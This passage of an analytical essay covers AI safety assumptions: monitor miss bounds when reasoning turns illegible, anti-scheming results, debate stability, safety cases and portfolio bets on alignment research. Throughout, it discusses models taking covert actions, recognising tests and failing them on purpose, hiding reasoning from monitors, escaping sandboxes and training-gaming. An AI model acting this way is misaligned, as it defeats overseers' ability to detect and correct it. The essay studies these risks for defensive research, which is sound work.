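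Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses while reasoning stays legible, and let *q* be the probability that legibility fails. If we assume the worst, that the monitor catches nothing once legibility fails, then

P(miss) ≤ *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

With *m* = 2% and *q* = 5%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. With *q* = 30%, it is 0.314. The table also gives the bound for better monitors.

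| Chance that legibility fails | Monitor misses 2% | Monitor misses 1% | Monitor misses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.0595 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.314 | 0.307 | 0.30 |

When the chance of failure is 30%, even a perfect monitor barely lowers the bound. Taking a percentage point off *m* helps almost as much as taking one off *q*, but *m* can fall by only two points. Halving *q* to 15% while keeping the original monitor would reduce the bound to 0.167.

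Developers could also add a monitor that does not depend on legible reasoning, such as one that watches actions. If it caught half the harmful actions after legibility failed, the bound would fall from 0.314 to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164.

A good sign of failure can help even more. Suppose a test before deployment detects 80% of legibility failures with no false alarms, and developers hold back every model that fails it. Of the models that pass, 0.06/0.76, or about 7.9%, have illegible reasoning. The bound for those models is about 0.097, even though the monitor has not improved.

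It also matters whether *q* describes separate actions or the whole model. Suppose a model takes 20 harmful actions. If each action independently has a 5% chance of illegible reasoning, the chance that the monitor misses all 20 is far below one in a trillion. But if there is a 5% chance that the model's reasoning is illegible throughout, the chance of missing all 20 could be about 5%. Structural assumptions are usually closer to the second case, because the same architecture and training produce everything the model writes.

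The two numbers also need different kinds of evidence. If a monitor catches all 149 harmful actions in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of actions of that kind. But trials like these on today's model, however many we run, can't give us the probability that the next model will reason illegibly.

### Two assumptions about what a model reveals

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) states that its results relied on the company's ability to read and trust the models' reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI also warned that models may have become better at recognising tests, which could have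 affected the figures.

Stating a result's structural assumptions makes the result easier to use a year later. OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment on Astra knows to check monitorability first.

Collin Burns's proposal for recovering a model's knowledge also came with the assumption that the model does not actively try to obscure its representations. He did not claim that his method could detect lies by a deceptive model, such as one playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and thought it might need changes to do so.

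It is hard to tell when this assumption fails. Researchers can train a model to hide what it knows and measure how much worse a probe performs, but this shows only how much a failure would degrade the probe, not whether another model is hiding anything. A probe result with nothing suspicious can't settle the question either, because successful concealment would produce the same result.

Burns's answer to the human-simulator problem rested on an assumption that is easier to test. He guessed that a model would consistently represent only a few features resembling truth, perhaps what is true and what people would say is true. If a search could list them all, developers would need only a little more information to pick the right one. For example, three yes-or-no facts could pick out one of eight candidates. If the search kept finding new candidates, that would be evidence against the assumption.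 The experiments in which CCS learned a fictional character's opinion are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### The stability assumption in AI debate

The most precise structural assumption in this area comes from research on AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check. One AI splits a claim into subclaims, then splits one of those, and so on, until a person can judge what remains. Another AI tries to expose mistakes along the way.

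A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing an easy question into ones too hard to answer. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. Both AIs can quickly confirm that it is not prime. The dishonest one can still claim that it is, divide the possible factors into intervals, and assert that no interval contains a factor. One of these assertions must be false, but the opponent can't show which without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

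*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A *prover* breaks a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, only assigns them probabilities. The prover earns rewards by showing that a probability is too high or too low. If one of 12 subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/12 chance of being false. The prover then has almost nothing to gain by challenging any of them.

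The same tactic can defeat a correct argument. If a conclusion needs all 12 subclaims, an estimator can cast serious doubt on it by slightly doubting each one, even though every one is true. The stability assumption excludes arguments as delicate as this. Let *z* be the correct answers to *q* subclaims (*q* is now a number of subclaims, not a probability), and let *M* be the rule that combines answers into a conclusion. The argument is *ρ-stable* at that step if, for every ε > 0 and every random set of answers *z′* in which each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong,

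P(*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies of a drug found that it works. Suppose 8 of 12 did, but two of those eight, picked at random, are wrong. Each of the eight then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps that must all be right fails if just one step, picked at random, is wrong. Each step then has only a 1/12 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 12.

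An argument with *q* subclaims has a ρ of at most *q*, because the conclusion changes only if at least one answer does. The assumption is therefore informative only when ρ is well below *q*. A ρ that low is plausible for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, but most mathematical proofs don't have one.

### What stability buys and how to test it

Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. With *d* levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that on almost all questions an honest prover's expected payoff is at least

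1/ρ^(*d*+1),

whatever the estimator does. They also prove that a good enough estimator can keep any prover's expected payoff down to

P(prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. This second bound does not need stability. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol will reject some true claims, but it still won't reward false ones on average. A failed assumption therefore makes the method less useful without making it unsafe, which is the opposite of what happens with a chain-of-thought monitor.

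Stability also makes training practical. With *q* subclaims at each of *d* levels, an opponent who chose subclaims at random could need about *q*^*d* debates to catch a single flaw, or about 249,000 for 12 subclaims and five levels. With ρ = 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates before training gets a useful signal. However, the estimator in the proof may need computation proportional to 2^(3*q*), which is about 69 billion for 12 subclaims, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

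Stability is easier to test when researchers know the rule *M*. If it is written down, a computer could calculate ρ for the prover's answers by checking the 4,096 possible combinations of answers to 12 subclaims. In an ordinary argument, the rule exists only in the judges' heads. Researchers could take questions with known answers, reverse some of the subclaims, and ask judges whether the conclusion still follows. They would have to look for the smallest sets of reversals that overturn the conclusion, because the definition covers the worst pattern of errors, and random reversals would make arguments look more stable than they are.

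The prover's average payoff is another possible sign of failure. With ρ = 4 and two levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, while one that is right half the time earns at most 1/128 plus η. Developers could in principle use this gap to check whether training had worked, but only if the estimator plays well. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game and found that the theoretical guarantees did not reliably hold. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. A high payoff could therefore mean that the estimator is weak.

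This is evidence against a different assumption, that training reaches the kind of equilibrium the theorem describes. Anyone who uses the theorem has to state that assumption too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes stability and good human input among its assumptions. A systematic human error in the final judgement could skew the whole debate even if every argument were stable.

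The assumption has changed since 2025. The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines another weakness of that version, which obtained stability by a majority vote over pieces of evidence that had to be independent, although the protocol could not verify that they were. The corrected definition limits how likely each answer is to be wrong but lets errors occur together, so an argument can be stable even if its evidence shares a source. Stating the assumption as a formula made these problems much easier for critics to find than if the paper had only remarked that arguments should be robust.

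### Safety cases as conditional claims

Companies have begun to make claims of this kind about training itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes *safety cases* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal the company called an "aspirational north star".

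The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning, several of which protect or test assumptions. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and developers should set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

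According to 卜's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that prepared the safety case must write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Developers must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the case. This comes close to requiring them to specify what would show that the case has failed. But a security vulnerability is usually easy to recognise once found, while reasoning may become less legible gradually. A safety case that depends on legible reasoning therefore needs a threshold for legibility set in advance, because a team under pressure to finish a run will be tempted to tolerate one more small decline.

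In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI acknowledged that effective monitoring depends on monitorability, which it measures during training and before deployment. It also uses several layers of protection to rely less on any one of them. How much this helps depends on whether the layers' assumptions can fail separately. If two layers each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail 1% of the time when the failures are independent and 10% of the time when they have the same cause. A jump in capability could be such a cause, since it might help a model both escape a sandbox and plan without writing its plans down.

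Outside assessors will check some of the assumptions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research agreed to assess at OpenAI:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke it do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

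The fourth claim supports the third, because a record with no detected attempts is weak evidence if attempts would have gone unnoticed. Apollo should therefore settle the fourth before giving the third much weight. Readers may not be able to check all of Apollo's reasoning, since OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

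### What makes an assumption useful

A useful assumption is *weak*, meaning that it requires little of the system. "Every step of the model's reasoning appears in its text" is a strong assumption, and tests have shown it to be false. "A harmful plan of this difficulty needs at least one recognisable step in the text" requires much less, and may be enough for a monitor to work. An assumption can also be so strong that it contains the guarantee. For example, developers learn nothing by assuming that a model is honest and concluding that its reports are honest.

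The assumption should also be measurable. Christiano hoped his alignment scheme would end up depending on "clearly defined and measurable quantities", so that researchers could study how they change as models grow. One of his examples was the extra computing power an aligned system needs. A theoretical argument might show that this extra amount is limited, but it matters a great deal whether the system needs 1.01 or 101 times as much.

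Chain-of-thought *controllability*, the share of cases in which a model alters its written reasoning as instructed, is a quantity of this kind. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on a benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks in early 2026. A developer whose safety claim relied on models being unable to control their reasoning could have announced then that the claim would lapse at, say, 30%. Astra later scored 93% in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, far above that limit. The two tests may not be directly comparable, but a difference this large would at least have forced a review.

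A quantity that is easy to calculate can still be a poor basis for a safety claim. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to base capability limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor the model. This is harder to measure but much more relevant to a safety claim.

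Finally, developers should be able to check the assumption before deployment. They can check stability for arguments with an explicit rule, and they can partly check legibility. They mostly can't check Burns's assumption that a model isn't hiding anything, so that assumption works better as a limit on where to use a method than as a premise in a safety case for a very capable model.

### Assumptions about models stronger than any yet tested

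The most important assumptions may be the ones nobody can test on weaker models. OpenAI concedes part of this, saying that new levels of capability bring emergent complexity, which makes it hard for safety cases to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Soares and Yudkowsky object to tests made before an AI could win, and their objection applies to written reasoning too.

Abilities usually carry over to later models, so a weak model's success on a test supports the assumption that a later model will be able to do the same thing. A test on a weak model can't support an assumption of inability, such as "the model cannot plan this without writing", because a stronger model may succeed where the weak one fails. It can only count against that assumption, which is probably false for stronger models too if the weak model succeeds.

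When a result assumes that the stronger model can't do something, developers can test that assumption on the model itself, using versions saved during training, before it has access to anything important. But a model that recognises the test might fail on purpose, so failure is weak evidence of inability unless developers have first trained the model specifically to succeed.

Safety cases also need a margin for the next model. Suppose a safety case requires that a model without chain of thought cannot solve competition problems that take people 60 minutes. Astra, at about 31 minutes, would meet the requirement, but another 8.6-fold increase like the one from Sol to Astra would take its successor to about 266 minutes. Developers would have to repeat the test several times during the successor's training rather than once at the end.

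Some assumptions would still be impossible to test. Methods that become useless rather than dangerous when an assumption fails, as debate does without stability, are therefore preferable. Where no such method exists, developers have to estimate the chance of failure by judgement and say that they did. If a developer thinks legibility has a 5% chance of failing and a critic thinks it has a 30% chance, they can agree on every measurement of the monitor and still reach bounds of 0.069 and 0.314.

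## How to bet on which structure will last

If a developer thinks legible reasoning has a 5% chance of failing and a critic thinks it has a 30% chance, they can improve slightly on guessing by asking whether removing the feature would reduce capability, whether it recurs across independently designed systems, whether developers have other reasons to keep it, and whether it survives training pressure. All four tests rely on evidence about present systems, so each can mislead.

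### Four tests for persistence

Structure that a model's performance depends on is safer to build on than incidental structure, because developers who drop it lose performance. Researchers can test for this dependence by disabling a feature and measuring what the model can no longer do. But the test only shows how much one trained model depends on the feature, and developers might lose much less by training a new model without it. An engine stops if a mechanic removes the carburettor, yet carmakers replaced carburettors with fuel injection. The performance lost by removing a feature can also fall suddenly when someone finds a substitute.

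A feature that recurs across independently designed systems probably solves a problem that they all face. But few AI systems are independent, because developers read the same papers and train on overlapping text. Recurrence is evidence only that a feature doesn't depend on whatever differs between the systems. For example, truth probes worked on both Mamba and a transformer, but the two had learned from the same text, so the probes' success may depend on that text.

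If developers have commercial reasons to keep a feature, its survival doesn't depend on their concern for safety. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to current AI development as a whole, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They argue that the present approach has a head start in expertise and investment and that its continued progress reduces the incentive to fund alternatives. They also see no mature rival to it.

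However, the version of the feature that survives for those reasons may be useless for safety. For example, a customer who wants to follow a model's reasoning may be satisfied with a tidy summary. The paradigm that Shah and colleagues expect to continue is also so broad that it could last for decades without human text or readable reasoning. They define it by more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms.

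The most direct test is to train against the feature, for example by rewarding a model for fooling a probe, and see how much of the feature survives. The result applies only to the kind and amount of pressure used in the test, and a longer run or a more capable model might still break the feature. Researchers also need a separate measure of behaviour, because a monitor can't distinguish a model that has learned to hide bad reasoning from one that has stopped it. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor as a training signal for this reason.

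The table gives rough judgements for four features.

| Feature | Does removal cost capability? | Does it recur? | Other reasons to keep it | Does it survive training pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based training | Yes, a great deal at present | In all leading models, but perhaps not in the brain | Strong: expertise, software and hardware | Not applicable, since it supplies the pressure |
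| Linear representations | Probably, for some concepts | In transformers and Mamba, after similar training | Weak: nobody chose them | Partly: truth probes did worse on models trained to lie |
| Human-text pretraining | Yes for language, no for chess and Go | In all leading language models | Strong: customers want systems that handle language | Concepts mostly do; motives depend on the rewards |
| Legible reasoning | Unclear: long serial tasks need written steps, but perhaps not readable ones | In most reasoning models, which share much of their training | Moderate: it helps people find faults, but writing costs computation | Doubtful: it depends on what training rewards |

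Gradient-based training looks like the safest bet, and legible reasoning looks like the riskiest. Human text is a good bet for someone who needs a model to have human concepts, but not human motives. Linear representations are the hardest to judge because developers didn't choose them, and they will last only if training keeps producing them.

### Structure that people build and structure that training finds

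Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first but later holds the system back. A more general method that uses far more computation then overtakes it. In chess, programs based on human understanding of the game lost out to deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper while researchers tend to design methods as if the amount available to them were fixed.

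If he is right, hand-built structure is a poor bet for alignment. Suppose a developer gives an AI separate modules for beliefs and goals so that people can inspect each one. A rival who trains a single large network would probably overtake that developer, and the methods for inspecting modules would not work on the rival's network. A safety tool built on its designers' theory of how models think, such as a fixed list of phrases that are supposed to reveal deception, has the same problem.

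Structure that emerges from training may last even as cheaper computation makes hand-built structure unnecessary. Training gave language models a truth direction that nobody designed, presumably because it helped them predict text, so a larger training run on similar data will probably produce one again. Cheaper computation can also make emergent structure clearer. For example, more capable models have tended to represent truth more consistently.

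Sutton recommends building in only methods that can discover structure. By this standard, a procedure for fitting probes is a better bet than any particular probe. ARC's search for explanations fits the recommendation even more closely, since Christiano hopes to find them by gradient descent. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, he adds that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

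The bitter lesson is a weaker guide for safety than for capability. Sutton is concerned with what works in the long run. He accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and short-term help may be enough for a safety result. Some hand-built structure has also lasted. Image networks still used convolution, which applies the same small filter all over a picture, long after researchers discarded most of their other ideas about vision.

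Emergent structure can also disappear if developers change the data. Shah and colleagues point out that the first superhuman Go program had trained on human games. Its self-taught successors did not need whatever it had learned about how people play. Legible reasoning emerges from training on human text, so it could disappear in the same way.

### When a specific project is the better bet

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. The specific one has a 0.4 chance of success, but its result counts only if the structure it relies on still exists when people need it. The general one has only a 0.05 chance of success, but its result counts whatever happens. If *s* is the probability that the structure persists, the specific project is the better bet when

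0.4*s* > 0.05, or *s* > 0.125.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a structure can be worth using even if it will probably disappear. At the threshold, it is seven times as likely to be gone as to remain. If it has a 20% chance of disappearing each year, *s* is 0.8^*t* after *t* years, which is 0.134 after nine years and 0.107 after ten. The specific project is therefore the better bet if people will need the result within about nine years.

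The answer depends heavily on how likely the structure is to disappear each year. At 20% a year, it has a 67% chance of disappearing within five years. The rule of thumb that Scott Alexander applied to transformers gives a 36% chance of a comparable shift over the same period, and under his rule the probability that transformers persist would stay above 0.125 for 63 years. But monitorability declined from one OpenAI model to the next without anyone abandoning the transformer, so a researcher should estimate the rate for the particular feature, not the paradigm.

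The model also assumes that a result is worth nothing once its structure has gone, and that a failed general project is worth nothing either. Let *r* be the share of a successful specific project's value that remains after the structure disappears, and *g* the value of a failed general project. The specific project is then better when

0.4[*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*] > 0.05 + 0.95*g*.

| Assumption | Persistence needed | Years at a 20% yearly loss |
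|---|---|---|
| Nothing remains in either case | 0.125 | 9.3 |
| The specific result keeps 10% of its value (*r* = 0.1) | 0.028 | 16.1 |
| The failed general project is worth 5% of a success (*g* = 0.05) | 0.244 | 6.3 |
| The lapsed result does harm worth half its original value (*r* = −0.5) | 0.417 | 3.9 |

Once *r* exceeds 0.125, the specific project is the better bet even if its structure is certain to disappear. Research that teaches people how training works could quite possibly exceed that threshold. The last row describes a method that stops working without anyone noticing, such as a monitor that keeps giving reassuring results. This kind of failure cuts the nine years to less than four, so detecting that the structure has gone may be worth more than several extra years of persistence.

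Shorter timelines favour the specific project. If people need a result in three years, the specific project's chance of being useful is 0.4 × 0.512, or about 0.20, which is four times the general project's chance. The real gap may be larger, because general work is often slow. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and doubt that approaches with general theoretical guarantees will be ready in time, so they focus on measures that developers could quickly add to today's training methods.

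Uncertainty about timelines doesn't simply average out. Suppose people are equally likely to need a result in three years or in fifteen. The specific project has about a 0.11 chance of being useful overall, still twice that of the general one, but nearly all of this comes from the three-year case. In the fifteen-year case its chance is only 0.014. A funder who can support both projects has some reason to do so, since they pay off in different circumstances. (If AI takes fifteen years, researchers could also start again with whatever structure exists by then, provided they have enough time to study it.)

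### Projects that fail together

A funder with several projects has to consider whether they depend on the same structure. Suppose one success is enough, and each project has a 0.4 chance of success, independently of the others. If all the projects rely on the same structure, and it has a 0.5 chance of persisting, the chance that at least one of *n* projects proves useful is 0.5(1 − 0.6^*n*).

| Specific projects already funded | Chance that one proves useful | Gain from another specific project | Gain from a general project |
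|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

The first specific project is four times as valuable as the general one. After four specific projects, adding the general project is slightly better than adding a fifth, and after ten it is worth about 20 times as much as another specific project. Projects that depend on this structure cannot raise the chance above 0.5, however many there are.

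Specific projects can also diversify the portfolio if they rely on different structures. If each of the ten projects relied on a different structure, and those structures persisted or disappeared independently, the chance that at least one project proved useful would be about 0.89. An eleventh project of that kind would add four times as much as a general one. A funder should therefore look for specific projects with different assumptions before concluding that diversification requires general work.

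It is hard to tell how different the assumptions are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is still 10%. They then compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them.

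Three of these techniques fit easily into today's training: learning from human feedback, learning from an AI's feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. In their analysis, all three could fail under the same five conditions: extreme or sudden gains in capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, tasks that are not much easier to judge than to do, and dangerous generalization from alignment training. Such generalization could make every technique fail except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

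Dung and Mai found that debate combined well with representation engineering, which reads and alters concepts in a model's activations. Together, the two techniques covered every condition in their comparison except dangerous generalization, though Dung and Mai were unsure what debate would cost. They also expect representation engineering to work on systems of any capability, which is probably too optimistic, since one activation probe did little better than guessing on models that researchers had trained to lie. The comparison is exploratory and marks each condition as present or absent without estimating how often it would occur. But it supports a rule that also follows from the model above: a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions.

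### Christiano's bet

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before then. ARC's most ambitious goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't be used to answer.

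Taken alone, those estimates favour existing methods. If we treat 0.75 as their chance of persisting and keep the model's 0.4 chance of success, a specific project has a 0.30 chance of being useful, three times ARC's. But the field already has many specific projects, and with these numbers, a general project with a 0.10 chance of success becomes the better addition after five of them.

Christiano's argument depends on the same kind of correlation. Much current research tries to shape how a model generalises by adjusting its training. He calls these bets promising but "very correlated", because very capable models might start *training-gaming* (pursuing whatever behaviour training rewards) however developers arrange the details. Monitoring and control methods could likewise fail together once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour. Better detection would reveal the problem, but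 developers might still have only these methods for fixing it.

The structure that matters most to Christiano is how generalization depends on training, rather than the transformer. He explained in the discussion that other approaches rest on an empirical bet that generalization is sensitive to parts of training that developers can change without losing much performance. He thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if training-gaming were unavoidable. Generalization could turn out not to be sensitive in this way even within the current paradigm, and choosing tools that also work on other architectures would not protect researchers from that.

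One reader objected that most alignment research adds training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and saw only a very weak case that this would work for superintelligence. Christiano counts such adjustments as existing methods and is more optimistic than the reader that they will help. If the reader is right about what most alignment research does, the field's bets are even more concentrated than Christiano's categories suggest.

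Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of removing the risk entirely would lower it to 18%. His estimated reduction is smaller, presumably because success would not remove all the risk and might be possible later without the work ARC does now. He still thinks very few other opportunities compete with it.

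The bet also takes less work on average if ARC would find out within 6–12 months that it was failing, as Christiano thinks it well might. Suppose a general project would take five years but has a 50% chance of proving hopeless after one. Its expected length is three years, so a 5% chance of success works out at about 1.7% per year of work instead of 1%. Long-shot projects are much more attractive if researchers specify early results that would persuade them to stop.

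The weakest part of this comparison is its assumption that the two bets are independent. Very fast progress could both break existing methods and leave ARC too little time, so ARC would be less useful as a backup just when people needed one.

### How funders and laboratories divide their bets

Most published figures show how much funders spend, but not how far the work depends on present-day structure. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others work on particular themes and hedge across timelines.

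Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving co-founded. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the aim as faster progress towards higher-confidence alignment, or evidence of what stands in the way. This is a bet on rigour, which is different from generality. Part of Resolution's team came from Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. Results based on that theory could be rigorous and still hold only for systems that learn in that way.

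Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for work on controlling AI that may be misaligned. An initial $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The three grants make different assumptions, so they are somewhat less likely to all fail for the same reason.

Funders are less diverse. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, lists about $1.8 billion in expected giving for the year, though some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving. If its grantmakers misjudge which features will last, much of the field could make the same mistake.

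Work that aims to assume little about current systems seems to be much smaller in scale. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on ARC's agenda, though Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly. RESI, the new Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, looks for mechanisms whose guarantees can be analysed and would still be meaningful for superintelligent systems. Its founders include cryptographers, and it plans to state its assumptions explicitly and publish impossibility proofs.

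Among the laboratories, Google DeepMind has described its bet most openly. Shah and colleagues' first core assumption is that the current paradigm will continue, and they consider what would happen if it didn't. If progress stalled, their plans would be less relevant, but there would also be much less danger. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of the plans would no longer fit, and the company would have to fundamentally rethink its approach. They accept this risk partly because nobody can design practical safeguards without some idea of how developers will build AI.

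OpenAI has paid for a small hedge. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published in February 2026, announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. That is less than a twentieth of Resolution's grant. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI wants some of this research to stay useful if today's leading methods stop working for more capable AI. The fund covers subjects including cryptography, game theory and computational complexity. With OpenAI's contribution, it had over £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

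Under the decision model, the best portfolio for a field that already has many projects is mostly specific work with a modest amount of general work. But these descriptions don't show whether the specific projects rely on different structures, which could matter more in the model than the exact share of general work.

### Whether developers can make structure last

Developers partly control how long a feature lasts. They choose how many times a network loops through its layers, what text it learns from, and whether graders see its chain of thought. If such choices halved the yearly chance of losing a feature from 20% to 10%, the specific project in the model would remain the better bet for almost 20 years instead of nine. If people need the result in five years, its chance of being useful would rise from 0.13 to 0.24. Better research would have to raise the project's chance of success from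 0.4 to 0.72 to achieve the same improvement.

However, developers usually have to give something up to preserve a structure. Dung and Mai call what is lost in making a system safe, often performance, the *safety tax*, and a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. Developers lose little by keeping human text in pretraining as long as it also makes models more capable. Keeping reasoning in readable text could put them at a disadvantage if a rival learned to train latent reasoning efficiently. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to accept the tax, since they face less commercial pressure.

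When developers compete, a feature is also less likely to survive at all of them than at any one of them. If five developers each have a 95% chance of keeping a feature for another year, and decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is only 77%. But developers watch one another, so if one gained an advantage by dropping the feature, the rest could follow. An agreement could help preserve the feature if outsiders could check that developers were complying.

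Some features are also beyond a developer's direct control. OpenAI limited Astra's looping to keep its reasoning legible, but the model was still less monitorable than its predecessor. A developer can require a model to write out its reasoning but can't make the model need that writing to do its task, so a promise to keep the chain of thought guarantees little. A promise to keep monitorability above a measured level would protect more of what supervisors use, but the developer would have to be willing to delay or retrain a model that fell below it.
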